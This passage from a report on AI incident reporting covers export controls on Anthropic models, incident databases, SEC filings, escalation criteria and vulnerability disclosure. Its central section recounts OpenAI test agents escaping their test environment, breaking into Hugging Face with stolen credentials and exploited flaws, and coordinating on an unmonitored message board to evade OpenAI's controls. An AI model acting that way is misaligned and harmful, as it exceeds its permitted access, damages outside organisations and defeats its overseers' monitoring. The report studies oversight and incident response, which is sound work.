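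The general order followed on 12 June. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, or giving any foreign person access to them. Just Security explains that the department has regularly used such letters to restrict semiconductor sales to particular buyers in China, but had never issued one this broad.

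Such letters are not public, so an official at KISA could not look up the rule that had cut off the agency. Anthropic could not explain much either, because the U.S. government had given it no specific details of the security concern. *South Korea's Access to Anthropic's 'Mythos' Restricted by U.S. Export Controls* (Hong, 2026) reported that South Korea's government was still assessing the situation two days after the order.

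The restrictions ended on 30 June, after 18 days (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), but the Korean partners still had to wait for access to Mythos 5.

On 1 July, an official at South Korea's science ministry said the ministry was in contact with Anthropic but had confirmed nothing beyond the company's public announcement, according to *美정부, '앤트로픽 AI 수출통제' 해제…韓 글래스윙 협력 재개되나* (안, 2026), an article in the Korean outlet iNews24. It was unclear when KISA, Samsung, SK hynix and SK Telecom would regain access. SK Telecom's position was especially uncertain because the White House had objected to the company by name before it objected to the models.

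The interruption may have done little damage, because KISA had been using the model for less than two weeks and had presumably not built much around it. The OECD's *U.S. Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Model Disrupt South Korea's Cybersecurity Collaboration*, an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI events, classifies the interruption as a hazard because nobody had reported actual harm. But if losing access kept KISA from finding a serious weakness during those 18 days, it would be hard to show that the order had caused the delay.

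Anthropic has since begun drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. If someone chose to share a score with KISA, the agency could learn how serious a jailbreak was without learning the technique.

### The five cases compared

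| Case | First known to notice | How the news travelled | Time taken | Who changed what | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte in Australia | A university researcher | Researcher to newspaper, then to the department and Deloitte | 35 days from the press query to a corrected report | Deloitte corrected the report and repaid A$97,587 | Which model made each error; whether anyone told Microsoft or OpenAI |
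| Unit 8200 | Journalists and their sources | Newspaper to Microsoft and the public | 50 days from the article to Microsoft's announcement | Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services | Which AI models the unit used |
| Claude through Palantir | Journalists' sources, unless Anthropic asked earlier | Sources to newspaper; other contacts disputed | Nearly six weeks from the raid to the report | No known change to the model as a result of the report | What Claude did; what Palantir told Anthropic |
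| Azure OpenAI accounts | Microsoft | Microsoft to a court, then the public | About five months from discovery to lawsuit | Microsoft revoked access and added safeguards | When OpenAI learned of it |
| South Korea | Amazon's researchers, for the jailbreak | US government to Anthropic, then a public statement | 18 days from the order to its end | Anthropic withdrew the models and later restored them | When the Korean partners regained access |

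Those who first noticed the problems had different kinds of knowledge. Rudge knew what a colleague had written, the Guardian had sources in the organisations involved, and Microsoft had technical records of its own service. For the heating assistant, the advice charity would be in Rudge's position. Any specialist could check Deloitte's report because the Australian department had put it on its website, but the assistant gives its answers in private conversations, so the charity would depend on students bringing those answers to it.

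Press attention also sped up the response. After an official found broken links in July, Deloitte got a routine list of formatting issues. In August a journalist asked about invented books, and a deputy secretary was on the phone the same afternoon. The two problems differed in seriousness, so publicity explains only part of the difference. Still, a charity that reports three misled students to a city's IT desk should probably expect a response closer to July's.

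None of the five cases includes a documented fault report that went from a deploying body through an integrator to the developer. Such reports may well exist unpublished, since a city and its supplier would have little reason to publicize one that got the model corrected. Microsoft's lawsuit became public because Microsoft wanted it to, and the Australian letters became public through freedom-of-information law and a Senate inquiry.

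## How notice travelled after the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and datasets. Neither company was using the models as a customer, and Hugging Face had no part in the test, so the incident doesn't show what an integrator owes a city when a service fails. However, both companies left a detailed, dated public record that summer of how they learned about the misbehaviour. It took these two expert companies a week after the intrusion had ended to trace the AI agent to its developer.

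### From the first activity to the public attribution

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions in a forensic timeline. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline at length. OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August.

| July 2026 | What happened | What the companies knew |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | OpenAI's agents are active outside their test environment | Neither company has recognised the activity |
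| 11–13 | The agents work inside Hugging Face's systems until its staff cut off network access | Hugging Face discovers an intruder but not its origin |
| 16 | Hugging Face publishes a notice, having already told law enforcement | Hugging Face knows that an AI agent broke in, but not which model it ran on |
| 17 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data | OpenAI asks as a customer, unaware of its own role |
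| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems | OpenAI sees no connection to Hugging Face |
| 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials | Both companies recognise the connection |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public learns the source |

The date of detection depends on what counts as detection. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, gives the date only as "earlier this week". The company's later timeline ends on Monday 13 July, after its staff had cut off access. But according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several of the company's security tools had produced signals while the agents were still at work, and nobody had put them together or raised their priority.

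There was more argument about when OpenAI noticed the intrusion. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", right after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers. Reuters reported that OpenAI had noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI replied that the reporting contained inaccuracies but did not elaborate (Seetharaman, Satter and Cai, 2026).

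OpenAI's August report largely supports Reuters' account. OpenAI's staff did find an anomaly themselves on 19 July, but it was in OpenAI's own research systems, and they connected it to Hugging Face only the next day. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* instead dates the realisation to 16 July. The technical report dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July, in a timeline Willison compiled from OpenAI's talk at a security conference.

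OpenAI also had earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted it to suspicious activity. Responders traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board during a test, and on-call staff decided the test could continue (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). An internal team had seen an agent use such a board a month earlier. On 5 July, responders found a much more serious compromise and took the affected software offline, but testing resumed two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

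Outsiders have checked only part of this record. The independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research analysed the models' behaviour, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the whole week in which OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the source. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its key findings. OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts agree on the main dates, although OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's account.

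### How the companies made the connection

On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to help it, not to admit responsibility. OpenAI's investigators had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. In its own investigation, it had also found the same outside account and the hostname of an OpenAI server.

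The companies made the connection by comparing specific technical details. Hugging Face's public notice had contained no hostnames or account names that OpenAI could have checked against its own records. A hostname in an attacker's traffic may belong to another victim, and publishing it could warn the attacker, so there are good reasons to withhold such details. A private message to the hostname's owner avoids most of these problems. If Hugging Face already had the hostname by 16 July, such a message might have saved several days.

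Those days mattered to OpenAI because Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems but could not stop them at the source. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's tests were still gaining control of more of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The FBI could not have told OpenAI much, because Hugging Face had reported an attack by an unknown model.

A public body in Hugging Face's position would probably have taken longer. Hugging Face had the skills and computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with AI, and it had recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside server. Even so, the safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies those models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines.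 A simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need one. To follow this advice, a city that depends on an integrator for its IT would probably have to ask the integrator or the national cybersecurity agency who would do the analysis and which model they would use. OpenAI gave Hugging Face wider use of its models, through its programme for trusted cyber defenders, only after the incident.

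### JFrog, Modal and the other companies involved

JFrog heard from OpenAI before Hugging Face did. JFrog makes Artifactory, a program that stores and distributes software packages, and OpenAI's agents had exploited weaknesses in the copy that OpenAI ran. OpenAI's responders found the damage on 5 July and reported a vulnerability to JFrog the next day, five days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

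News of the software vulnerability therefore reached another company faster than news of the agents' behaviour reached OpenAI's own incident leaders. Security teams are used to reporting vulnerabilities in commercial products, and it is obvious whom to tell. OpenAI's staff had no equally clear rule for what to do when agents started leaving each other messages, and OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety or security incident.

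JFrog announced fixes on 27 July. In *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), JFrog said that its cloud customers were already protected and that it had told customers running their own copies to upgrade. Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reports that the release notes listed eight CVE identifiers, the public serial numbers of known software vulnerabilities, with credit to OpenAI.

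A customer deciding how urgently to upgrade still lacked some useful facts. Neither company had confirmed that the agents had used these flaws, and JFrog had not disclosed what access an attacker would need, as it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* pointed out. OpenAI's August report later identified one exploited flaw as CVE-2026-66384. JFrog wrote that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event", but did not date that event. Other customers with their own copies may have waited longer.

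Modal, a cloud company, rents out computers on which customers run their own programs. One customer had put an application online that let anyone run code without logging in, and the agents used it as a base for the intrusion. Modal said its platform was not compromised and no other customer's work was affected. Its technology chief, Akshat Bubna, confirmed the customer's involvement to Reuters and then to Axios on 28 July (Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026)). Fortune (2026) reported the next day that Hugging Face had amended its timeline to make clear that the agents had not hacked Modal itself.

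Modal's position resembles AWS's on Bedrock. It seems a fair way to assign blame, but someone still has to warn the customer. Modal did not say in its statement when the application's owner found out.

OpenAI also found that its models had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services during the incident, and for a few more accounts in other tests. It promised to notify the services' owners directly and did not name them publicly. The account holders would then depend on the services to tell them, much as a city depends on its integrator to pass on an alert.

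OpenAI's agents had been on Hugging Face before the July intrusion. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run used six users' exposed access tokens, a kind of password for software. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that agents had also probed the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. OpenAI has no evidence linking this activity to the July intrusion. An internal OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access around the same time in May, but it may not have known that Hugging Face was involved. A warning then would have given Hugging Face more than six weeks to prepare.

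OpenAI has since set itself stricter rules for internal notice. It aims for its monitoring system to alert security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI also plans to settle who decides about telling affected outsiders "where appropriate", but its published plan gives no deadline.

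### The European Commission's questions

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) says that OpenAI also disclosed the incident to the AI Office. Anthropic made a similar disclosure in the summer, saying that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that in October the Commission sent both companies requests for information, asking for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. The question about EU organisations suggests that the companies' earlier disclosures had not made clear which countries the victims were in. A government trying to find out whether its own public bodies were among the victims would need to know this first.

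Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

### Whether the law required a report

Herbosch and Bastians argue that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that it may not cover future incidents. Others doubt that it covered this one. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies at all to models that escape from a test. The doubt arises from the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market.

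The Act's research exemption fits one of the two OpenAI models fairly well. That model, which was responsible for most of the activity, was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The exemption applies less clearly to the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI also sold it to customers. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the intrusion and ran code on one of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could argue that the version under test had reduced safeguards and was not the product it sold. But if removing safeguards were enough to exempt a model already on the market, a developer could take its most dangerous tests outside the Act just by choosing how to run them.

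If the duty applied, the Code of Practice's five-day reporting period for serious cybersecurity breaches would have run from 20 July, when OpenAI recognised its models' involvement, to 25 July.

The Commission may be able to act without settling this. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research, and that obligation is separate from reporting. But the same exemption could apply there too, and legal experts had already questioned in October whether the Act reached that far.

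California's SB 53 seems even less likely to have required a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compared the incident with the four kinds of critical safety incident that appear in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Three require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. Only the fourth, deception of the developer, could have applied, and it has further conditions.

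Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had used every means available to finish the task. The exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception probably didn't apply, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not planned an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was showing a materially higher catastrophic risk, because the incident caused limited financial damage and no injuries.

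They wrote in July, before OpenAI and its reviewers had described the agents' message board in detail. The board somewhat strengthens the argument for deception, since the agents used it to coordinate their way around OpenAI's controls. But using an unmonitored channel is not quite the same as deceiving someone, and the board has little bearing on the question of catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer has to know a great deal about an incident before it can tell whether the law requires a report, when the purpose of the report is to establish those facts. OpenAI took five weeks after its first announcement to publish a full technical account of this incident. A law could instead require a short notice at once and the details later, as the AI Act does by allowing incomplete first reports. Arnold and Llerena would accept slower reporting for many incidents so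 that staff can concentrate on containing them.

Voluntary disclosure worked reasonably well here, since OpenAI named itself the day after it recognised the connection. But Hugging Face had already made the break-in public and had evidence that pointed to OpenAI, so silence would have been risky. A developer whose agent had entered a small public office without anyone there noticing would face much less pressure to disclose it.

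Even a report that reaches Brussels may not reach the government concerned. Arnold and Llerena point to Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have a confidentiality agreement. They had the United States in mind, but it could also let the AI Office warn a ministry in Nairobi or Seoul if such an agreement were already in place.

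## What incident records and trial runs of reporting rules show

Three public databases record thousands of AI incidents, enough for researchers to count incidents by the kind of harm people noticed and the companies involved. The databases contain much less about who warned whom, because most entries come from news stories.

### The main incident databases

Each database has its own definition of an incident, as Sidhu and colleagues describe.

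| Database | What it counts | Where entries come from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harms and near misses involving an AI system | Editors and submissions from the public |
| AIAAIC Repository | Events that became public and caused harm or could have | Editors and submissions from the public |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Events in which AI led to harm, with hazards listed separately | News reports, grouped into events |

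Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged the three databases and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. About 68% of them appeared only in the OECD's monitor and therefore came from the news. Large companies and English-speaking countries get more coverage, so they are overrepresented. The databases contain some cases from elsewhere, including one about Meta's advertising based on Greek-language articles. But if a city corrected its heating assistant after a phone call from a charity, none of the three would normally list the incident.

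Entries can also be late. Where the records gave both dates, the median gap between the start of the harm and the date under which a database listed the incident was 117 days, and for a quarter of these incidents it was 485 days or more. This is only a rough measure of how long harm goes unnoticed, because someone may have complained privately on the first day, and the researchers counted from 1 January when a record gave only the year.

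Many entries don't identify anyone who could fix the problem. For 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents involving malicious use, the entry lists no organisation that provided or deployed the system. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) describes a similar gap in the evidence on cyberattacks, where most effort has gone into testing what models could do for an attacker and each party sees only part of an actual attack.

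### What companies told their investors

Allmendinger and colleagues used the merged records to test whether companies warn investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later cause. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, must describe any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and sorted both the incidents and the warnings into 24 types of risk. They had filings from both before and after 1,901 of the incidents, and in half of these cases the company mentioned that type of risk in neither period.

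They linked incidents to companies using the EU AI Act's definitions of provider and deployer. They called the supplier of a component, such as the developer of the model inside the heating assistant, an "upstream provider". Claude Opus 5.5 assigned these roles by reading each record and the articles it cited, rather than relying on the databases' own labels, which can be misleading. For example, the AI Incident Database lists hackers who tricked Meta's support chatbot as its deployers.

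A second model independently coded a tenth of the incidents. The two models agreed closely on who had made the system (the provider), scoring 0.86 to 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed less on who had been using it (the deployer), scoring 0.66 to 0.84. Even with the articles available, the deployer was harder to identify than the provider.

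The companies reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%, in SEC filings. Of these, 27 appeared in current filings, which companies use to announce important events, and six in quarterly or annual filings. An integrator that told its customer, the regulator and the developer on the first day would still count as not having reported if it left the incident out of its SEC filings. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often companies conceal failures from the people who need to know.

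The number may also be low for an innocent reason, which is that some incidents are too minor to matter to investors. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the matched incidents, and one misleading answer in Google Search is unlikely to affect someone's decision to buy Alphabet's shares. Investors would care even less about a few hundred people losing a heating allowance, unless a lawsuit or fine followed.

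Companies had warned of the relevant type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they provided the AI system but did not deploy it, and in 24% of those where they deployed it but did not provide it. Deployers may think a general warning about defective products is enough, although a provider can change an AI system's behaviour without telling them. The mix of companies in each group may also explain the difference. Tesla, for instance, had warned of the relevant type of risk in 93% of its incidents because its filings describe crashes involving driver assistance.

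Allmendinger and colleagues describe seven incidents in full, and in two of them one company clearly provided the system and a different organisation deployed it. In one, a researcher found that emotion-recognition tools from Microsoft and Face++ interpreted black basketball players' faces more negatively than white players'. In the other, Stanford researchers showed that speech recognition from five large companies made about twice as many errors for black speakers. But these deployers were researchers who were testing the products and published what they found, so the two cases reveal little about what happens when a customer discovers a fault during ordinary work. In a third incident, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. The record doesn't name the robot's maker, so we can't tell whether Amazon needed to inform an outside supplier.

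The researchers left upstream providers out of their main results. Including them added 53 incidents and barely changed the percentages. The 53 don't include every incident involving another company's model, because the count left out incidents already in the sample and developers that don't file with the SEC. OpenAI, one such developer, was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. The heating assistant would drop out of the study if its integrator were also a private company, because a city doesn't file risk warnings with the SEC either.

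### Faults inside a cloud host

A host's internal records can show what happens before a fault becomes news. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses Microsoft's records of incidents in services such as Azure OpenAI from June 2020 to February 2024. The researchers examined hundreds of thousands of incidents for general patterns and a much smaller set of severe ones in detail, but company policy prevented them from giving exact numbers. Several of them worked at Microsoft, and the two lead authors did the work as interns there.

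People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of those in Microsoft's other cloud services. These people included both Microsoft's engineers and its customers, but the researchers don't say what share each group reported. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which partly explains the high figure. Monitoring may have improved a good deal since February 2024.

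One monitor in the study raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. It can detect an expired password or an overloaded server, but it would miss the heating assistant's wrong answer because the call itself technically succeeded. Chen and colleagues note that users often identify and report invalid outputs. People's reports were also less likely than the monitors' alarms to be false (6.6% against 11.0%). A host would be wrong to trust a customer's complaint less than its own software.

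Reports from people were harder to route, however. Staff had to pass 14.3% of them to another team, compared with about 9% of the monitors' alerts, which usually include the name of the failing service. These figures come from within one company, where any engineer can look up which team runs a service. A complaint passing from a city to an integrator and then to a host would presumably be misrouted more often.

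In the study, after an incident was recorded, engineers took about 1.7 times as long on average to limit the damage if it involved generative AI. The averages were 1.12 units for generative AI incidents and 0.65 for other incidents, but the study doesn't give the actual hours. It also doesn't give detection times.

Most of the severe incidents were slowdowns, outages or failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved invalid output, including 10.7% where answer quality had fallen and 3.8% where a content filter had malfunctioned. The causes were often mundane. For example, a faulty processor could make a model produce gibberish, so a hardware fault is a fifth possible explanation for the student's wrong answer.

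Engineers ended 22.4% of the severe incidents with an improvised fix, such as blocking an abusive user. They went back to an earlier version or configuration in 15.2%, adjusted settings in 13.0%, repaired or expanded the infrastructure in 12.1% and changed code in 7.6%. Partners or customers made the fix in 10.0%, for example by rewriting a prompt or switching to a more stable model. The remaining 19.7% went away without intervention.

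Retraining the model is not among these categories, which is unsurprising because the researchers studied how Microsoft restored services, and retraining is far too slow for that. The host can therefore record an incident as resolved, for example after a customer rewrites a prompt, while the developer's model still has the flaw.

### Ten incidents and eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, asked which incidents a national authority should pass on to other countries. They drew up eight criteria from existing AI laws and from the rules of other fields, such as public health and finance:

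1. AI was a cause of the incident.
2. No legal exclusion applies, such as one for military systems.
3. The incident is dangerous enough to escalate before anyone confirms harm. This covers help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control.
4. The incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, in which case assessors judge them together.
5. The harm belongs to a recognised category and reaches level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale.
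6. Containing it requires several countries to coordinate.
7. Permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. It was a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries.

An incident that meets the third criterion goes straight to escalation. The Hugging Face intrusion, which happened after the researchers' assessment, might well have qualified as a loss of control. Incidents that don't meet the third criterion generally need both severe harm and a cross-border effect. The researchers then worked through ten documented incidents on paper, asking at each step what evidence would have been available at the time, and varied the facts to see when the result would change.

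| Result | What it means | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Countries need to coordinate | State-sponsored hacking with Claude Code; mass production of sexual deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian websites built to feed propaganda into AI training data |
| Alert (2) | Other countries should be told or may need help | A database exposed by a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer |
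| Discard (3) | No international response | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a violent user |

In the last of these, OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, but the company allegedly didn't alert the authorities, and the user later carried out a school shooting. The test discarded the incident because AI could have helped detect the danger but did not cause it. By the same reasoning, an integrator's failure to forward a city's fault report would not count as an AI incident, however much harm followed.

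The trial shows that the criteria can be applied consistently enough to produce an answer, but it is weak evidence that they are the right ones. The researchers wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. None of the ten incidents was an ordinary mistake in a public service, and all had already come to someone's attention, so the trial couldn't test whether a reporting system would have found them.

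Two of the five escalations, the deepfakes and the psychological harm, are also doubtful on the researchers' own scale. The researchers write that both escalated after assessors grouped many small harms together, but that neither reached level 4 in any single category, because the scale has no good description of distress or lost dignity. Each scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for adding those scores up. An assessor who applied the scale literally might have escalated only three of the ten cases.

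### One fault in five countries

The grouping step addresses a weakness in existing laws, which mostly treat each incident separately. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 sexual images an hour without the consent of the people shown. A regulator assessing complaints about single images would see harm to one person each time and miss the scale of the problem.

An invented example shows how this could work for benefits. Suppose a model tends to ignore the second of two exceptions in a rule, and public offices in five countries use assistants built on the model. Suppose also that each regulator investigates only when at least 1,000 people have been wrongly told they don't qualify.

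| Country | Offices | People misled at each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 150 | 600 |
| France | 3 | 180 | 540 |
| South Korea | 2 | 260 | 520 |
| Kenya | 1 | 400 | 400 |
| Austria | 2 | 120 | 240 |
| All five | 12 | | 2,300 |

No office comes near 1,000, and no country does either. All five regulators could therefore apply their rule correctly and do nothing, even though the model has misled more than twice as many people in total as any of them would tolerate.

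The fault is just as hard to notice. If one misled person in 100 complains, each German office can expect one or two complaints, which its staff could reasonably take for misunderstandings. Someone who received the complaints from all 12 offices would have about 23, all describing the same kind of error.

To connect the complaints, that person would need to know that the 12 assistants use the same model, and preferably the same version. The complaints would be in several languages and about different benefits, so the model's name might be the only visible link between them. The public databases wouldn't solve this. When Allmendinger and colleagues merged the databases' records, they deliberately kept separate entries for different organisations that caused the same harm, so the 12 offices could have been counted as 12 incidents. That is sensible for a study of individual companies, but it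 hides a shared cause. Sidhu and colleagues list counting one model's failures across many deployments as an unsolved problem.

Grouping reports is also risky because similar errors may have different causes. If the French and South Korean offices had caused their errors by loading old rulebooks, their 1,060 cases would not belong in the total, but the remaining 1,240 would still be enough for an investigation. If the Kenyan office had also done this, only 840 would remain, and the developer would face an investigation that the rule didn't justify. It would still be better to group reports provisionally and ask the developer to test the model than to wait for every office to prove the cause.

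Gomez and colleagues point to a precedent in the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which requires a financial firm to combine related technology incidents that have the same root cause. The act's rules also set measurable thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients, a disruption of more than 24 hours or effects in at least two member states. A similar duty would work well if one integrator had supplied all 12 offices. But a firm has to combine only its own incidents, so with 12 integrators, the developer or a body that received reports from all five countries would have to group them.

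The researchers argue for mandatory reporting partly because developers can see dangers nobody else can. This is convincing when the developer runs the service itself, but less so when the model is on Amazon's cloud or in an isolated government installation, where the developer may see no conversations. In that case, the duty to report has to start with the body deploying the model or the integrator.

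### Harm at a steady rate

Even a grouped count doesn't work well for continuous harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. There is no single event to report, and a threshold based on the number of people would be exceeded every week. Gomez and colleagues instead propose reporting abnormal rises in the rate. They say this would require agreed categories of harm, continuous monitoring and a baseline, none of which yet exists across developers.

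A city could do a small version of this on its own. Suppose it asks its assistant the same 500 test questions every week and normally gets 10 wrong answers. Chance alone would rarely push that number above 18. If the number rose to 25 the week after the developer changed a filter or the integrator moved to a new model, the city would have good reason to report the change before any resident complained. It would still have to correct the usual 10 errors, since they can do harm even when the error rate stays the same.

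### Tabletop exercises

Governments can also rehearse incidents in tabletop exercises, where participants play through an invented crisis and decide what they would do as new information arrives. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three such exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government had publicly backed, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model with downloadable weights and few safeguards, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

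The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis and spent time debating whether they were in one. They depended on what the developer chose to tell them and had no reliable way to check it. Negotiating with other countries was too slow to help. The officials suggested using public funding and procurement to get more information from developers. Because all the players were officials, the exercises could not test how a developer or a cloud host would respond to a government's call. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate American series that also put its players in government roles, as members of a simulated National Security Council committee.

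Two exercises by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had a broader group of participants. The first, on 13 June 2024, lasted four hours and brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry, according to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024). They practised sharing information about a cyberattack involving an AI system. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* also lists international participants, and the agency planned to use the lessons in a playbook for future incidents. CISA does not appear to have published measurements, such as how long a warning took to pass between companies. Both exercises were about security, so they would not have covered a model that misreads a benefits rule.

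Few organisations seem to have practised even the security case. In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries, some of them from frontier AI companies, met in London for a closed discussion. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, participants thought that many organisations had never tested their response plans. They also said that confidentiality clauses usually stop companies in a supply chain from seeing each other's data, so each can plausibly claim that a fault began elsewhere. These are opinions from one meeting, but a city could check them cheaply by inventing a complaint from a charity, asking its integrator to pursue it as if it were real, and recording how many days pass before someone at the developer replies.

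## How warnings and fixes for software vulnerabilities pass between companies

Software companies have been passing warnings to one another since the late 1980s, even though they also have confidentiality clauses and argue about who is at fault. They usually use coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a vulnerability first tells those who can fix it, then tells the public on an agreed date. Telling the public immediately would also alert attackers. If nobody ever told the public, customers wouldn't know they needed to update, and the company responsible would have little reason to hurry.

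### From a private report to a public advisory

Suppose a security researcher discovers that an outsider can replace the heating assistant's rulebook through a badly protected upload page. The CERT coordination centre (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University calls this researcher the finder. The reporter, often the same person, notifies the vendor, which is the company that created or maintains the product. Here the vendor is the integrator. The deployer has to install the fix. If the city runs the software itself, the city is the deployer. A coordinator helps when the others can't manage alone.

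The case would normally go like this:

1. The researcher sends the integrator a private report with enough detail to reproduce the problem.
2. The integrator confirms it, judges how serious it is and agrees on an embargo with the researcher. This is a period in which both keep the details secret.
3. The integrator, or another authorised organisation, reserves a CVE identifier.
4. The integrator writes and tests a fix, and warns any other companies that use the same code.
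5. On the agreed day, the integrator releases the fix with a public advisory that lists the affected versions.
6. The city installs the fix, or blocks the upload page until it can.

Unlike the charity reporting a wrong answer, the researcher can put pressure on the vendor by threatening to publish the vulnerability. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the initial report, even if the vendor has no fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in other companies' products, normally allows 90 days. A short deadline can leave customers exposed to a publicly known weakness, but a long one gives attackers more time to find the weakness themselves.

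A coordinator is most useful when the vendor doesn't answer. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, an online guide for researchers, describes several vendors who ignored an unknown researcher but responded within days to CERT/CC, a coordinator. This is one person's experience, but it is plausible. The same applies when a small city writes to a large company and gets no answer.

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann, Manion and King, 2017) sets out the method and covers how the process goes wrong. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists some common failures. Vendors and reporters stop replying, details leak before the agreed date, and some cases involve too many vendors to manage. Sometimes attackers are already using the vulnerability, which is a strong argument for ending the embargo early, because secrecy then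 mostly keeps the information from defenders.

### Who can issue a CVE identifier

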